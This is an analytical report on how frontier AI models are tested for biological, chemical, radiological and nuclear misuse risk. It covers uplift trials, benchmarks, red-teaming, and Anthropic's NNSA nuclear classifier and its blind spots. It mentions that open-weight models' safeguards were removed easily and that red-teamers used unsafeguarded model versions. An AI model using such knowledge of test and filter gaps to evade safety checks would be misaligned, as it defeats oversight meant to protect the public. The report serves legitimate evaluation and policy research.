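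Physical skill is the obvious explanation. A beginner can score on a question test by copying the model's answer, but carrying out that answer in a laboratory takes weeks of careful handling. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching a practitioner and failing repeatedly. Even moving a measured drop of liquid can take students more than 50 attempts. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model, which fits the idea that some skills are easier to show than to describe.

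SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that inexperience is a weak defence against misuse because the simplest route needs only foundational laboratory skills.

The trial gives each side some support. Growing cells was thought to depend heavily on skills learned from a mentor, yet 55% of beginners managed it with only the internet. More than four in five failed to assemble DNA, but that task requires choosing the right pieces and materials before any hands-on work, so poor manual skill cannot explain all of those failures.

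Bad advice explains some of the failures. Models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials to participants. The model group placed its first orders for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to order the right ones. Joe Torres, who led the trial with Luca Righetti of METR, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that models gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) also found frequent incorrect advice in the participants' conversations with the models (*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

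Beginners may also be too confident to notice bad advice. In the computer study, beginners using models were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% sure.

Participants may also have failed to draw out what the models knew. Everyone in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using language models, but 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph, which might have helped a model diagnose a failing experiment. Heavier users did not do significantly better at growing cells, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether more effort would have helped. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

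How long the 2025 result stays useful depends on which explanation matters most. Better models can quickly fix bad advice, but they will do little for poor manual skill, at least until they can watch and correct somebody at work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice than those the participants had used, including on the choice of DNA pieces. This is good reason to expect more uplift today, but it doesn't show how much, because no beginner acted on the new advice. As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models.

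### What an agent would change

The laboratory trial tested models mainly as advisers. An agent could take over much of the computer work, such as comparing DNA sequences with software instead of writing them out from memory. That would address one of the participants' worst problems and give beginners fewer chances to overrule correct answers. For computer steps, an agent's score may therefore predict what its user can achieve better than a question-test score does.

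Robots extend this to some physical steps. In ABC-Bench's laboratory check, a model wrote working scripts for a robot while a person loaded the materials. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) claims that GPT-5 made a DNA-assembly procedure 79 times more efficient. Improving a procedure that already works is more relevant to the expert threat model than to the beginner's, since beginners struggle to get it to work at all.

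Somebody still has to obtain the materials, keep the equipment running and notice when a culture looks wrong. A beginner is also unlikely to own a robotic laboratory, and a company that rents one out can check its customers and their orders. The 2025 trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, so it did not test whether AI helps with either. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, says end-to-end risk is very hard to test, so evaluators rely on "snapshots" of parts of the process.

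A future trial could add a third group that uses agents, alongside one that uses chat models and one that uses only the internet. Comparing the agent and chat groups would show whether the extra abilities that agentic evaluations measure help a person in a laboratory. No published trial has tested this at any scale.

### When a human trial is worth its cost

A human trial can cost less than creating a question test. METR (2026) puts the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for creating VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Time is the bigger problem, because the trial took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four leading models while it was under way. Testers can run an existing question test on a new model in days.

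METR therefore proposes running trials about twice a year, independently of any company's release schedule, and using them to check the automated tests that developers run on each new model. This division of labour seems right, provided that testers also run the automated tests on the exact models the participants use. In one such comparison, from the 2025 trial, models that beat virologists on VCT gave beginners at most a moderate advantage in the laboratory. Leading models now score higher on VCT, and a single comparison cannot show how quickly uplift rises with the score.

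A trial is worth paying for when its result could change a decision that cheaper tests cannot settle. If a model does badly on every relevant test with its refusals removed, a trial would add little. A developer that intends to apply strong safeguards whatever the result has no reason to delay a release for a trial, because it can release the model with those safeguards and tighten them if a later trial shows they need to be stronger.

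That option disappears once a developer publishes a model's weights, because it cannot recall the copies. RAND tested several open-weight models and found their abilities comparable to those of the leading models. It also removed the open-weight models' safeguards easily and cheaply. The case for a trial before release is therefore strongest for a very capable open-weight model, or for the first of several similar ones.

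The trial also has to be able to detect an effect that would matter. With 76 people in each group, a trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 55% to 74% on a task like growing cells. On the full core sequence, the success rate would have to triple, from 6.6% to about 20%, to be detected as reliably. Organisers who can't recruit hundreds of people should probably choose intermediate outcomes that about half the beginners reach, although these provide less evidence about the whole route.

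As a middle option between a question test and a full trial, testers could give each new model the questions that beginners asked in 2025 and have experts mark the advice. This would be fast enough to repeat at every release and would use questions that exam writers struggle to imagine. It could not show what a beginner would have asked next after a better answer, or whether they could have followed the advice.

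Trials with experts remain the largest gap. METR expects them to be substantially harder, partly because they need closer oversight, and wants researchers to start piloting designs now. It sees the supply of skilled staff as a tighter limit than money. Funding is becoming easier to find. *Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, enough for dozens of trials on the scale of the one in 2025.

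## Adapting the tests to chemical, radiological and nuclear risk

All the uplift trials described so far dealt with biology, as did nearly all the question tests and agentic evaluations. OpenAI's risk category covers both chemical and biological weapons, but all seven tests SecureBio ran on GPT-5.6 Sol were biological. The "CBRN evaluations" chapter of Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, lists only biological results. (A system card is the safety report a company publishes with a new model.) In July 2026, Anthropic ran five automated tests on Claude Opus 5 for its thresholds on chemical and biological weapons, and all five were biological.

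Developers also consider chemical, radiological and nuclear hazards. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives a terrorist group trying to make chemical weapons as an example of misuse. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credits one developer with testing for all four hazards, although two of the question sets that developer used, SecureBio's virology questions and parts of LAB-Bench, cover only biology.

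### Why biology gets most of the attention

Biological risk gets priority mainly because a biological attack could kill far more people than a chemical one. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of transmission (2¹⁰). A chemical does not multiply, so the amount released limits the harm. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, asked for advice on both chemical and biological AI models. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) made recommendations only about the biological ones. It argued that evaluators cannot test for everything and should start with abilities that could enable harm on the scale of a pandemic.

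This is a good reason to test biology first, but a weaker reason to hardly test chemistry. Expected harm also depends on how many people attempt an attack and how often they succeed, and states and terrorists have used chemical weapons far more often than biological ones.

Biology also has a lot of open data that suits this kind of testing. Johns Hopkins cites 217 public datasets in the ProteinGym collection, each containing laboratory measurements of how changes to a protein affected it. A tester can score a model's predictions against these measurements, much as DRYLAB-Bench does. Chemistry has large public databases too, on properties such as toxicity and volatility, but they suit questions of fact better than tests of skill.

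Some developers also use biological test results in place of chemical ones. According to the essay *Mind the Chemical Gap* (2026), OpenAI uses biological evaluations to decide whether a model has reached its thresholds for the combined biological and chemical category. The main dispute about chemical testing is whether this is safe.

### Can biology stand in for chemistry?

*Mind the Chemical Gap* argues that biology tests can stand in for chemical tests only while biological and chemical risk rise together. Chemical weapons need different starting materials and supply chains than biological ones do, so a model could become more useful for making chemical weapons while its biology scores stayed below the alarm level.

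The obstacles in biology and chemistry also differ. A living culture multiplies on its own, so someone working in biology may struggle mostly to get it started and keep it alive. Making ten times as much of a chemical takes ten times as much starting material, and a larger vessel heats and cools differently, so a method that works in a beaker may fail in a vat. A test on assembling DNA would not show whether a model can anticipate that kind of failure.

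The essay claims the support of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban. It calls the OPCW's March 2026 report on AI the first acknowledgement at treaty level that combining the two hazards has drawbacks. The evidence it gives for this is thin, so its argument has to be judged without the OPCW's authority. The blunt criticism it presents as commentary on the report comes from notes dated November 2025, about four months before the report came out.

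A biology score is a fairly good guide to a model's chemical ability. It is a safe guide only if the model is never much more capable in chemistry than in biology. This is often a reasonable assumption for general-purpose language models, since a new model is usually better at both. But a company can train a model specially on chemistry, or deliberately weaken its biological ability. Johns Hopkins describes a comparison by ESM3's developers of versions of that protein-design model trained with and without data on worrying viruses. Leaving out the data made the model worse at predictions about viral proteins, with little effect on its predictions about other proteins. If a language model's developer similarly removed hazardous biology, the biology score would fall, but the model's chemical ability might not change. A tester who relied on the biology score would then think the model safer in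 both fields.

Expert ratings of Claude Mythos 5.1 give another reason to doubt that biology can stand in for chemistry. In September 2026, Anthropic reported how specialists had scored the model's help with weapons scenarios from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2. Of the three chemists, two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which is roughly a 3, and the third gave it 0. If the two higher ratings are right, the model's help was more alarming in chemistry than in biology, and biology was a poor stand-in. This is only a warning sign, because there were so few chemists and there is no way to know whether they and the biologists applied the scale alike.

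There are also good reasons to keep the two together. Toxins belong to both fields, and Anthropic says that skill at designing biological sequences could help with new toxins as well as more dangerous pathogens. Chemists and biologists share many laboratory methods, and their tests need similar secure computers, marking programs and transcript reviews. Evidence from one field can also apply to the other. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, as a challenge to the idea that a lack of hands-on experience would stop someone making a biological weapon. One determined man's success with an explosive is weak evidence of how often others would succeed with a virus, but it is a reason not to treat the need for hands-on skill as an absolute barrier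 in either field.

These are mostly arguments for sharing staff and equipment. A developer could do that by running one chemical and biological testing programme and still report two results, each with its own alarm level. The system card for Opus 5 shows why separate results would help. Anthropic did no dedicated chemical weapons red-teaming on the model. (In *red-teaming*, experts probe a system for harmful behaviour.) It used only automated tests because it judged that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Mythos 5. The threshold it was applying covers chemical weapons, but the tests were biological, so the conclusion about chemistry depends on biology scores and general observations of how the model works. Anthropic does monitor for chemical risks and block some requests about chemical weapons. Those safeguards reduce the risk but don't show how large it would be without them.

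### The chemical tests that exist

*Mind the Chemical Gap* lists four main public question sets. The last column of the table is an interpretation of what each score can show.

| Question set | Contents | What a good score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, chemistry section | Knowledge related to chemical weapons | The model knows relevant facts |
| ChemBench | More than 2,700 questions on chemistry in general | The model is good at ordinary chemistry |
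| ChemSafetyBench | More than 30,000 prompts on properties, legality and making substances | The model gives safe replies |
| SoSBench | 3,000 prompts in six scientific fields, including chemistry | The model gives safe replies |

The two largest sets mainly test what a model tends to do, including whether it refuses, so a model can score well and still have a lot of dangerous knowledge. ChemBench measures capability, but in harmless chemistry. The best ChemBench score listed in TakeOverBench's *Chemical weapons development* is 66%, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the listing had not been updated for 13 months.

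That leaves WMDP, whose chemistry section shows signs of saturation, according to TakeOverBench. A 2025 risk framework cited in *Mind the Chemical Gap* sets its alarm threshold for chemical risk at 43.3%, the experts' score on that section. Each question has four options, so after the usual correction for guessing, that score corresponds to knowing about 24% of the answers. If leading models score near the top of the test, they passed the threshold long ago, and it can no longer help anyone decide which of them needs stronger safeguards.

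None of these sets requires a model to carry out a task with tools, and there seems to be no public agentic evaluation of chemical weapons risk. A safe one could have an agent use a process simulator to plan how to move soap-making from a beaker to a factory vat, with a program checking the temperature, waste and cost. The agent would have to notice problems that appear only at the larger scale, whereas a written question would probably mention them. Passing would be weak evidence of danger, since thousands of chemical engineers can do the same and the simulator would leave out the handling of hazardous material.

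Anthropic's red-teaming of Mythos 5.1 did involve tools. The participants generally used a version without safeguards that had web search and research tools, and they worked through whole scenarios with it. This is closer to real use than a question set, and experts can notice mistakes that no marking program was written to catch. But it has no tool-free comparison, so the ratings cannot show what the tools contributed. Such exercises are also slow and depend on who takes part. ("Turning test results into a risk decision" discusses how much weight a panel of three can bear.)

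*Mind the Chemical Gap* proposes a different kind of test, in which the model gets trade records, satellite images and company filings and has to help an analyst spot a chemical weapons programme. This would suit agents well, and its creators could publish it because it needs no hazardous chemistry. However, it would measure how much AI helps defenders, and a model's score wouldn't show how much it would help an attacker. The essay expresses only moderate confidence that this test is the right remedy.

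### When the answers are state secrets

SecureBio can hire virologists to write a question and agree on its answer. A company can't do the same for every question about nuclear weapons, because some of the correct answers are state secrets. Employees without a security clearance can't write those questions or tell whether a model's reply is right. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the work as "challenging for a private company acting alone".

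Cleared government staff therefore have to write or score the nuclear test. They also need to run it on a computer system approved for secret information, because a correct answer from the model could be secret. Even the marks can reveal secrets, just as telling a pupil which of their true-or-false answers were right reveals the whole answer key. To avoid this, the government may tell the developer only whether its model is worrying, and may tell the public even less.

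This prevents outsiders from checking for the faults described in earlier sections, such as a low score caused by refusals, a small computing budget or only a handful of attempts. Some of this secrecy is avoidable, because publishing the number of questions and runs, the refusal rate, and whether the model had tools or safeguards would reveal no weapons knowledge. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that all three reports it examined were weak on examples of test material and on detailed elicitation conditions. Nuclear testers have a strong reason to withhold the examples, but usually a much weaker one to withhold the conditions.

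Digi24's *Guvernul SUA se teme că AI-ul ar putea crea o armă nucleară* points out that the science behind the first atomic bombs is 80 years old, and that North Korea built its weapons without a chatbot. For most governments, and even more so for individuals, obtaining the material is harder than learning the basic physics, because it takes facilities and a large organisation. Testing whether a model can help a beginner makes sense in biology, but for nuclear weapons it therefore seems less useful than testing whether the model would save time for a skilled, state-backed team. The second test would require experts who know where such teams get stuck, and they mostly work for governments.

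### The NNSA's work with Anthropic

The best-documented case is the testing of Claude 3 Sonnet by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA experts began red-teaming the model in April 2024. Anthropic believed it was the first time anyone had used a leading model in a top-secret environment. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and to include the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

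Firstpost noted in November 2024 that Anthropic had not disclosed any findings. Digi24 reports that both organisations later gave rather vague answers about the risks, and that it was unclear how much Claude or any other chatbot could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The public knows that the tests took place, which models they covered and roughly where they happened, but not the scores. There may not be any, because red-teaming can end in a written judgement.

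The numbers that Anthropic has published are about a *classifier*, a program that sorts conversations as a spam filter sorts email. After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave the company a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, written at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier, then generated hundreds of artificial prompts from NNSA examples, ran them through the classifier and had the NNSA check the labels. This meant that neither side had to hand over secrets or users' conversations.

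The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures measure how well the classifier recognises a topic, not whether Claude could have given useful answers to nuclear weapons queries or what share of dangerous answers Claude withholds.

They may also make the filter look better than it is. The filter missed 5.2% of weapons queries and got 3.8% of all prompts wrong. Every error was a missed weapons query, so about 73% of the prompts must have been weapons queries (3.8 ÷ 5.2), whereas such conversations are rare in practice. If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a filter that wrongly flags up to 3.6% of harmless conversations could plausibly have raised no false alarms. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, if one conversation in 10,000 were a weapons query, a million conversations would produce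 about 95 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones. Anthropic did find that the filter wrongly flagged some discussions of news from the Middle East. The company now summarises several flagged conversations together, which corrected those mistakes.

Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted by Digi24, thinks the cooperation is worthwhile but notes that secrecy means everyone has to trust the people who decide what goes into such filters. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to giving largely unregulated companies access to national security information at all. The NNSA's shareable list partly meets Khlaaf's objection, but it makes Stephenson's concern more pressing because outsiders can't inspect the list or the secret knowledge behind it.

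### What has happened since

A political dispute has put this work in doubt. O'Brien and Toropin, in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, report that in early 2026 the US president ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, quotes an NNSA spokesperson saying that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. Agencies had six months to phase the technology out.

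Nobody appears to have announced what the review decided about nuclear testing. Anthropic's *Genesis Mission partnership* lists the classifier among past projects with the department. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*, the company was working with US intelligence agencies again by June 2026, on a cybersecurity exercise. The order therefore did not end all secret testing of Anthropic's models, but the exercise doesn't show whether nuclear testing continued.

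OpenAI has a different arrangement, in which it plans to give about 15,000 government scientists access to its models, including for work on reducing the risk of nuclear war, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review those uses. The plan is to use the models, not to test what they could do for an attacker. However, cleared employees could help a developer understand a secret test result that the rest of the company is not allowed to see.

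In August 2026, the US government also finalised a voluntary scheme for testing leading models before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the standards are confidential and that neither side has to publish the results or say which companies took part. OpenAI's chief executive has said the company submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process "productive". It is not public whether the review covered nuclear risk.

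Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (December 2026) presented a public benchmark of nuclear policy questions, developed with the Center for Strategic and International Studies. It tests how models respond to scenarios that a government adviser might face. The benchmark could cause confusion because its results would not show whether the model could help build a weapon.

### Radiological devices

A *radiological dispersal device*, or dirty bomb, uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. It does not cause a nuclear explosion. The likely results are contamination, fear and an expensive clean-up, with far fewer deaths than from a nuclear weapon. A test for nuclear risk does not necessarily cover radiological risk, even though lists of hazards usually group the two together.

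A dirty bomb requires almost none of the knowledge that makes a nuclear weapon hard to design, so a model could fail every secret question about nuclear weapons and still be just as useful to someone planning a dirty bomb. A filter built to recognise talk of nuclear weapons might miss that person's requests too.

There is almost no public evidence on testing AI models for radiological risk. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) mentioned dirty bombs in its report on the NNSA classifier, but Anthropic's announcement refers only to nuclear weapons. The developer in the Future of Life Institute's summary tested radiological capabilities and remained below its alert threshold, but that threshold covers CBRN risks as a whole, so the radiological result is unclear.

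The main obstacle for an attacker is probably getting the radioactive material, which depends far more on licences, guards and detection than on technical knowledge. If so, both kinds of AI test would miss most of what determines the risk. A question test could check whether a model provides information beyond the public literature. A tool-using test of the remaining steps would come close to rehearsing a crime, and it is hard to see what safe proxy task could replace it.

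### The four hazards compared

The table gives the bottlenecks in general terms. Only the biological entry on tools has published scores behind it.

| | Biological | Chemical | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main bottleneck | Laboratory skill and troubleshooting | Making and handling enough material | Obtaining radioactive material | Obtaining weapons material, which takes an industrial programme |
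| What software can test | Much of the design work | Planning and simulated production | Very little | Calculation and simulation |
| Sensitivity of the answer key | Varies; testers keep the most relevant questions private | Varies; many basic facts are public | Probably more about security than physics (inference) | Partly state secrets |
| Public evidence | Many tests and several human trials | Question sets and a few expert ratings | Almost none | Descriptions of secret tests, without scores |
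| Would tools reveal much beyond questions? | Yes for software steps, though measured gains are modest | Probably, for planning and scale-up (inference) | Probably little (inference) | Probably, for a skilled team's calculations (inference) |

The chemical inference is the easiest to check because a soap-making task, run with and without a simulator, would involve nothing secret. For nuclear weapons, the case for tool-using tests depends on how much time a team spends on calculations that an agent could do, and on whether suitable software is available outside governments. The NNSA could investigate this by giving a model the same secret problems with and without tools. It could then publish the difference in percentage points, the number of problems and the refusal rate, while keeping the questions and answers secret.

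## Dividing the work between general evaluators and domain specialists

Only cleared government staff can write or mark the most sensitive nuclear questions, because the material is secret, but biology and chemistry tests can draw on a wider range of evaluators. A general evaluator such as METR knows how to elicit an agent's best performance, how many runs a result needs and how to catch cheating. A domain specialist such as SecureBio knows which problems slow people down in a laboratory, what a correct answer looks like and which details are too dangerous to publish. Few organisations have both sets of skills, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that few outside bodies can carry out rigorous and secure assessments.

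### The scarce skill at each stage

Dividing an evaluation into stages helps because the best organisation for one stage can be a poor choice for the next. The last column of the table is a judgement based on mistakes that testers have made or narrowly avoided.

| Stage | What somebody has to decide | Scarce skill | Who should lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who might attack, by what route, and what stops them | Knowledge of the hazard and of attackers | Specialist, with government |
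| Task writing | Which obstacle to test, and what counts as success | Practical experience of the work | Specialist |
| Environment | Which files, software and internet access to provide | Software engineering | Generalist |
| Elicitation | Which prompts, scaffold and computing budget to use | Experience with many models | Generalist |
| Running | How many runs to do, and how to treat refusals and crashes | Statistics and transcript review | Generalist |
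| Scoring | What earns a mark | Expert judgement, and statistics to check the marker | Both |
| Interpretation | Whether the model removes an obstacle | Both kinds of knowledge together | Both |
| Publication | What to print and what to withhold | Knowledge of the hazard | Specialist for the content, generalist for the methods |

Biologists can say which steps are hard, but they usually know little about who might attempt an attack. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the institute's first year, explains that detailed risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information about attackers and their possible routes. Governments hold most of that information, so they should help with the threat model even if others handle the remaining stages.

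A general evaluator who writes biology tasks from textbooks may well test something that is difficult but wouldn't stop anyone from succeeding. In the cress experiment, a software tester might write a task about the exact wavelengths of the lights, whereas a gardener would know that school seedlings are more likely to die from overwatering.

A specialist who builds the test environment alone can mistake a software fault for a gap in the model's knowledge of biology. ABC-Bench nearly had this problem when its agents could not open a laboratory manual. An evaluator who has tested dozens of models would suspect the web tool early. Elicitation also uses up tasks that specialists write. UK AISI tunes its prompts on one set of tasks and scores the model on another, because tuning on the scored tasks would inflate the result. If biologists write 60 tasks and the testers need 20 for tuning, only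 40 are left for scoring.

Scoring needs both domain specialists and general evaluators. AISI has domain experts write a marking guide, has a language model apply it, and then compares the language model's marks with those of human experts. The comparison matters most when scores are low. Suppose the automatic marker misjudges 10% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, and the tested model's true success rate is 10%. The reported score will be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, nearly double the true figure. If experts mark a sample by hand, a statistician can use their marks to estimate the error rate and correct the score.

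Interpreting the results is the hardest stage to divide. If a new model scores 0.7 on a task where the previous one scored 0.4, a generalist can judge whether chance could explain the difference, and a specialist can judge whether a plan that scores 0.7 would get anyone past the obstacle. A decision-maker needs both answers, and each may change the other. For instance, the specialist may notice that the extra marks all came from one trivial part of the task, which would send the generalist back to the transcripts. Frontier Model Forum says that people who review the design of a test need deep expertise in both evaluation methods and the hazard. In practice, that probably means two people who work closely enough to challenge each other's judgments.

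General evaluators and domain specialists have already worked together on how to report tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological tests. Its team included people from METR, SecureBio, the research organisation GovAI and Stanford University. This mix is sensible because generalists know that readers need the refusal rate and the number of attempts, while specialists know which example questions would be unsafe to print. Much remains unsettled, even among governments. At a meeting that AISI described, attendees did not resolve what evaluators should share when disclosing their methods might help someone reproduce a worrying capability.

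The division of work also has to fit the time available, because developers may give outsiders only a few weeks to test a model before its release. AISI's early plan had three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. If they suggest a worrying jump in capability, AISI spends another one to two weeks on tailored elicitation and some work by experts. A significant jump leads to full expert red-teaming and possibly an uplift study, which can take several weeks. This saves specialists' time, since generalists can run the first tier with questions that specialists wrote months before. But it works only if the quick tests catch every model that deserves a closer look, and AISI considers it an open question whether they do. It would be wise to have specialists examine a few models that pass the first tier, to find out how often it misses something.

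### Four ways to develop a test

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, proposes a more formal way to assign the work. It compares four arrangements for who should create a test, which someone else may then run.

| Arrangement | Main advantages | Main disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A government AI institute develops the test | Security, independence, access to classified information | Expensive; does little to build up other evaluators |
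| The institute develops it with contracted experts | Specialist knowledge, easier oversight, access to classified information | Expensive; takes effort to coordinate |
| Third parties develop it with grants | More evaluators, replication, room to experiment | Less quality control and public accountability |
| The AI company develops it | Expertise and low cost | Conflict of interest, less oversight |

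Four of their criteria concern the risk: how rare the necessary expertise is, how secret the information is, how urgently someone needs the test, and how strongly the test's creator wants to prevent the harm. Four others concern the method: how much access to the model it requires, what it costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily a government could verify the finished test. The abstract mentions nine criteria, but the text lists only these eight.

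The decision-maker applies these criteria in two steps. The first is to identify everyone *capable* of developing the test, which depends mostly on skills, security clearance, access and money. The second is to choose the most *suitable* of them, based on who would be fastest or most efficient and who is independent enough given the stakes. If a capable organisation has a conflict of interest, the decision-maker also considers whether a public body could tell if the test did not work, and how long that would take.

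Easy verification can therefore partly make up for a lack of independence. If a company writes a chemistry quiz to test its own model, any chemist can check the answer key. But an outsider would have to repeat the company's work to check a claim that it tried hard to get the model's best performance and failed. Independence matters much more for elicitation than for question writing.

Thurnherr and colleagues consider who should run two example biological evaluations. The first uses close access to a model and thorough elicitation to test whether it can give detailed help with advanced biological weapons. They assign this to government institutes, which can handle classified information and draw on the government's own weapons experts. The second uses human uplift studies to test whether a model can help with biological weapons by providing unclassified information. For this, they recommend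 that governments fund several third parties and perhaps also require AI companies to develop tests that others can verify.

The potential harm is large in both examples, but the work in the uplift example moves out of government because the information is not secret, the method needs little access to the model, and nobody is sure which routes to harm matter most, so several teams trying different approaches are more useful than one. Thurnherr and colleagues also warn against exaggerating the need for security clearances, because a large part of biological testing involves ordinary methods and troubleshooting.

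Uplift studies can cost more than the memo assumed. It expected them to be relatively cheap because they need no long technical development, but the 2025 laboratory trial cost nearly $2 million. A small non-profit couldn't pay that from its own funds, so the grant has to be large. The memo's many contributors include people from SecureBio, Apollo Research and the UK institute, the sorts of organisation that its recommendations would fund. That doesn't make the recommendations wrong, and the memo says authorship does not imply agreement with every point.

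### Three tests put through the sort

A *virology question set* is the easy case. Anyone who can recruit virologists and keep files secure can write one. The writers need no special access, because the same questions work for every model, and they need no clearance unless the threat model depends on secret intelligence. Government institutes, specialist organisations and AI companies all meet these requirements. A specialist organisation with a grant from someone other than the developer seems most suitable, because it would be quick and fairly independent. A second group of virologists could check the answer key. A general evaluator can then run the questions, as long as it records refusals and reads some of the raw replies.

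Far fewer organisations could build a *tool-using biology task* alone, because it takes biologists, software engineers and trial runs on a strong model that does not refuse. The task is also harder to verify, since an outsider who sees a low score cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill or the software was broken. Both problems favour joint development. A government institute could contract the missing experts, or two non-profits could share a grant. The general evaluator should try to cheat on the task before anyone uses it. The specialist should have people do the task by their usual methods. This might have shown earlier that ABC-Bench made its fragment task unnaturally hard for biologists by requiring a Python script.

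For a *nuclear test*, the first step leaves only the government and its cleared contractors, at least for the secret questions. General evaluators can still help with the parts that contain no secrets. AISI publishes Inspect, free software for building and running evaluations, and a weapons laboratory could install such a program on a secure computer instead of writing its own. An outside team could also tune the scaffold on harmless engineering problems and hand it over. The cleared staff would then have to supply only the questions, the marking and the interpretation. They would still need someone who can check the transcripts for signs of cheating, because no outsider will see them.

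### How existing organisations divide the work

METR's work on Anthropic's risk reporting shows how much a generalist can find. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed that section and judged that the evidence in the report did not establish this conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, mainly because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of the model.

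METR published an original and an updated version of its review of a section of Anthropic's Risk Report. METR recommends the original, which covers the report as Anthropic first sent it. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is the updated version, which anticipates Anthropic's changes. An appendix explains how METR did the work and how the versions differ. Publishing both versions is good practice, because otherwise a developer could fix the faults quietly and leave readers thinking the reviewer had found none.

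None of those criticisms required knowledge of biology. A reviewer of the chemical and biological section would need the same ability to spot bad surveys, and would also have to know whether the tests covered the obstacles that matter. Splitting a risk report by subject leaves that section to a specialist such as SecureBio, but the subjects overlap. METR's section covered automated research "in any domain", which includes biology. Whether an agent could run a harmful biological research project by itself is a question about both autonomy and biology, so each reviewer could reasonably assume that the other had dealt with it.

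The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) avoids this boundary by running laboratory studies and testing for biological, chemical and cyber risks itself, along with AI systems' ability to act independently. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, from December 2025, reports that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology task with AI as with only the internet, and that AISI checked feasibility in a laboratory. AISI also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model, though that alone does not show uplift. An institute with both laboratory results and automated tests can compare the two, which is necessary to learn what a test score means.

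Keeping all the work in one institute is risky. Thurnherr and colleagues worry that a government institute could become a single point of failure if its budget shrank. For now the British institute's budget is growing. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, reports £120 million in extra funding for AISI (the copy cited here prints the sums in euros) and calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates leading models. Even in a well-funded institute, though, a mistaken assumption shared by the whole staff could affect the threat model, tests and conclusions at once.

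In the United States, CAISI has shared some of the work with Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services. According to Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), Scale builds the benchmarks and does the technical testing, while the government provides subject expertise and interprets the results. The government is therefore the specialist and the private company the generalist, which makes sense where the relevant experts already work for government agencies, as many experts on dangerous pathogens do.

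The job of writing test tasks may have moved from the government to Scale AI. When the partnership began, Scale's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* described the government as creating the benchmarks and independent bodies as doing the testing. By 2026 Scale described itself as building the benchmarks. The company may only have been using loose language, but if the work did move, the quality of the tasks now depends on how closely officials check them. The original agreement also let developers choose whether to share their results with the government, so a developer could keep an alarming result to itself. Scale now argues for a more systematic arrangement with outside evaluators as its "backbone", which would also bring Scale more business.

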